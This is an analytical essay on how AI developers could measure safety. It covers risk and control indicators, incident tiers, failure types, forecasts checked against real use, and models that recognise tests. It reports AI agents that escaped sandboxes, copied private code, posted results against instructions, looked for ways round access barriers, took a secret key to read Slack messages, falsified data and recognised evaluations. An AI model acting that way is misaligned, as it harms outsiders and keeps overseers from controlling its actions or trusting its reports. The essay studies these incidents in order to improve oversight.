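The framework scores fail a crude check against the events of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall scores, 34 and 33 percent, and then disclosed most of that summer's escapes. Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent, and disclosed none. This doesn't mean that good frameworks cause accidents, because Anthropic and OpenAI were running some of the most capable agents on dangerous tasks, and they searched their old logs for problems. A fair comparison would have to allow for both differences, and twelve companies are too few to do that with any confidence.

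### Key risk indicators

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to connect such measures to decisions. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk that it will accept, preferably as a probability and a severity. It then chooses two kinds of measure:

- A key risk indicator is a stand-in for the level of risk. It is usually a model's score on a set of tasks, but it can also be something outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of language models.
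- A key control indicator is a stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of times a month that users get past them.

Each risk threshold has a matching control threshold. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that solves 60 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a specified level of security. The aim is to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. If the developer can't reach the control threshold, it must halt development until it can.

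At a fuel depot, the key risk indicator would be the amount of petrol in the tanks, and the key control indicator would be the share of alarms that work. So the control indicators are closer to what the chemical industry calls leading indicators. A high score on hacking tasks makes any fault in the safeguards more serious, but it isn't itself an overlooked fault.

It is difficult to translate a test score, such as 60 percent, into an annual probability of harm, such as 1 percent. Nuclear analysts can estimate the chance that an event would have led to core damage because they have a detailed model of each plant. For AI, Campos and colleagues propose breaking each route to harm into steps and asking experts to estimate the probabilities, but they concede that current methods make it hard to link test scores to the probability of harm.

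Developers use part of this scheme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in its original 2024 study had capability thresholds, which work like key risk indicators. But most companies describe them in words such as "meaningful uplift". Eight of the twelve companies scored by Stelling and colleagues got 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds for risk. OpenAI had one of the few such thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. It would be crossed if progress as large as that from its o1 model to o3 took a fifth of the time it did in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months.

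Numbers for safeguards were even rarer. No company scored above 10 percent for measurable limits on misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to defeat the safeguards may succeed. Campos and Papadatos co-authored the evaluation, which used their own framework as its benchmark, so a low score partly shows that a company prefers another approach, but it is easy to check that the numbers are missing.

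A threshold defined in words rather than numbers can still lead a developer to act. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability after the model broke out of a browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The company required stronger safeguards even for internal use of Astra and paused any work that didn't meet them.

### A four-tier table for AI agents

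The table below adapts the American oil industry's four tiers to AI agents. It is an illustration, and no company or standards body uses it.

| Tier (illustrative) | What it counts | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm to outsiders | Break-ins, stolen data and outages outside the company | OpenAI agents copy private code from Hugging Face |
| 2. Unauthorised action without harm to outsiders | An agent gets past a limit, but nobody outside the company suffers | OpenAI's long-running model posts its results publicly against instructions |
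| 3. Action stopped by a safeguard | Blocked connections, refused commands and halted runs | An OpenAI agent tries and fails to reach the internet on 8 May |
| 4. Overdue safeguard checks | Late tests of network isolation, late tests of monitors, unread alerts | Anthropic's test machines stay connected to the internet from April to July |

A developer would divide the first three counts by the number of agent sessions and report the fourth as a share of the checks that were due. Sessions are an imperfect divisor, just as hours worked are for a refinery. A company that added a million short customer-service chats would appear safer without changing anything in its research.

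The table would have given OpenAI little warning of the July breach. By 10 July its agents had caused events in each of the top three tiers, but those tiers can count only events that somebody notices, and staff had recognised only some of them. Tier 4 doesn't depend on noticing what an agent does, and the connection test that Anthropic's machines needed belongs in that tier.

A check can't be overdue if nobody has scheduled it, so a company with no rule about testing isolation would have a perfect Tier 4 score. Oil companies each choose their own Tier 4 measures, but AI developers could agree on two or three compulsory checks, starting with network isolation before every test of hacking skills. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI is adding limits on when agents can reach the internet, and monitoring that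 should block malicious agents as they act.

The Tier 3 count is the hardest to interpret. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 forbidden actions in a month, and the safeguards stop 800. If better safeguards stop 950 the next month, the count rises by 19 percent even though only 50 actions get through instead of 200. A worse model could produce the same rise under the old safeguards, which would stop about 950 of 1,188 attempts. The company could tell better safeguards from a worse model only by testing the safeguards with planted actions, because it may never learn about the attempts that succeeded.

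### Five failure types at AI developers

Tripod Delta's eleven general failure types can also apply to AI developers. The next table, also an illustration, matches five of them to weaknesses that OpenAI or Anthropic has acknowledged. For each weakness, the last column gives a question about something specific and recent, like the questions workers answer in Tripod Delta.

| General failure type | Weakness the developer acknowledged | Possible question for staff (illustrative) |
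|---|---|---|
| Incompatible goals | OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings | In the past four weeks, have you seen a task reward an agent for breaking a rule? |
| Maintenance management | More than 10 percent of Anthropic's training tasks had problems | In the past four weeks, have you used a task that you knew was faulty? |
| Communication | Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about internet access | In the past four weeks, has another team's set-up differed from what you had been told? |
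| Procedures | Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access when it did | In the past four weeks, have you run a test whose instructions were out of date? |
| Defences | OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had paid less attention to research tests | In the past four weeks, have you run agents that nobody was monitoring? |

The weaknesses are easy to match to the five types, which is a reason for suspicion. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its contractor could equally belong under organisation, and the false prompt resulted from the same misunderstanding. Both companies also acknowledged most of these weaknesses after an accident led them to look. Other developers may have the same faults and have had no accident, so the table can't show that these five types are the dangerous ones.

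The questions could work better because they would produce a score before an accident. A developer could test them by putting them to staff every quarter and comparing each research team's answers with its later incidents. The comparison could show that the types are useless. Staff would also have to trust that honest answers wouldn't be used against them, which would be hard to promise at a company being sued over an escape.

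### How quickly the readings go out of date

AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas a refinery's relief valves change little from year to year. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI designed to be difficult to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, although a mistake in the network gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. If a safety team had judged its barriers by what Sol could do, its assessment would have been badly out of date by December.

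Models' behavior can change just as quickly. In another of OpenAI's tests, models ran into a barrier, such as a message denying them access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

Past rates may be a fair guide to misbehaviour in chat but a poor one to hacking. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about the tools the model had used. The rates for 9 of the 20 changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

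### Forecasts checked against real use

The same study is a rare example of researchers checking a pre-release measure against behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. Another model graded the replies, and the share graded as bad became the forecast. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

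The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, though it had updated its method after the model came out. For the earlier models it made the forecasts in hindsight. These are the main results:

- When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84 percent of the time.
- Where a comparison with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts was possible, the simulation got 92 percent right and the usual tests 54 percent.
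- Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five.
- For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay as it had been for the previous model.

The 54 percent is the most worrying of these numbers. Tests of that kind appear in OpenAI's system cards, and they were barely better than a coin toss at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are probably always far more common than others, so even the forecast of no change would correlate well.

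The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers could fix. That explanation seems reasonable, but a safety team can't know before a release which of its forecasts will be this far off.

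The study also provides little evidence about escapes. Williams and colleagues checked forecasts after release only for ChatGPT conversations. They also simulated about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to agents. In the most realistic version, another model could hardly distinguish simulated runs from real ones, but this tested the simulation's realism, not its forecasts. The method also tends to miss rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including it.

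OpenAI has since used the method to forecast how Astra would behave as a coding assistant for its own staff. In 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a difference too large to be chance. In one of the 34, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI published the system card on the day of release, before it could compare the forecast with customers' use, and doesn't appear to have published that comparison since. The simulated tasks were also ordinary engineering work, unlike the hacking tests in which most of the 2026 escapes began.

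The nearest thing to a comparison for escapes comes from AISI's 122 runs in July, in 10 of which agents acted without permission. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions, and OpenAI says that Sol took two. If AISI divided the runs evenly among the seven models, Sol had about 17, and its two actions occurred in one or two of them. That is a rate of 6 to 12 percent, close to the 6.3 percent in AISI's later simulation. But with 17 runs the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about a third, and the simulation counted only completed supply-chain attacks. AISI also built the simulation from recent incidents, so it can't count as a forecast of them.

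### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises it is being tested could look safer than it is. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. If Astra recognised the test in half of its runs and falsified nothing in those, its rate in the others would be 0.34 percent, still about a hundredth of Sol's. But this correction works only if Astra writes down that it has noticed the test, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models had. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

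Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's internet might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. This is only partly reassuring, because models can misjudge what is real. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before going out of bounds.

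Williams and colleagues' method makes tests harder for a model to recognize because it starts from real conversations. When a model was asked to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of runs in every kind of traditional test as tests, along with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Its answers for the simulated conversations were much closer to its answers for real ones. This advantage may be shrinking for agents. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol when all tasks in which either model showed this awareness were left out.

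### Who takes the measurements

OpenAI designed most of the tests in its system card, ran them, graded many of them with its own models and chose what to publish. It has corrected the card several times, including after a misconfigured health test, and has added warnings that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish reliability. OpenAI deserves credit for those corrections, but outsiders could hardly have found the faults themselves.

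Outside testers have less time and access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies and found that none had promised not to interfere with outside testers' findings. Public data can help outside testers a little. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of old chats, and correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

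Developers sometimes act on poor results from their own safety tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the company withheld the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authority or describe its own work accurately. That was probably the right decision, but nobody will find out how often the model would have misbehaved with customers. The tests most useful to a cautious developer will therefore leave the least evidence of their predictive value. For models that are released, a developer could publish its forecast of the misbehavior rate on the day of release and the actual rate three months later.
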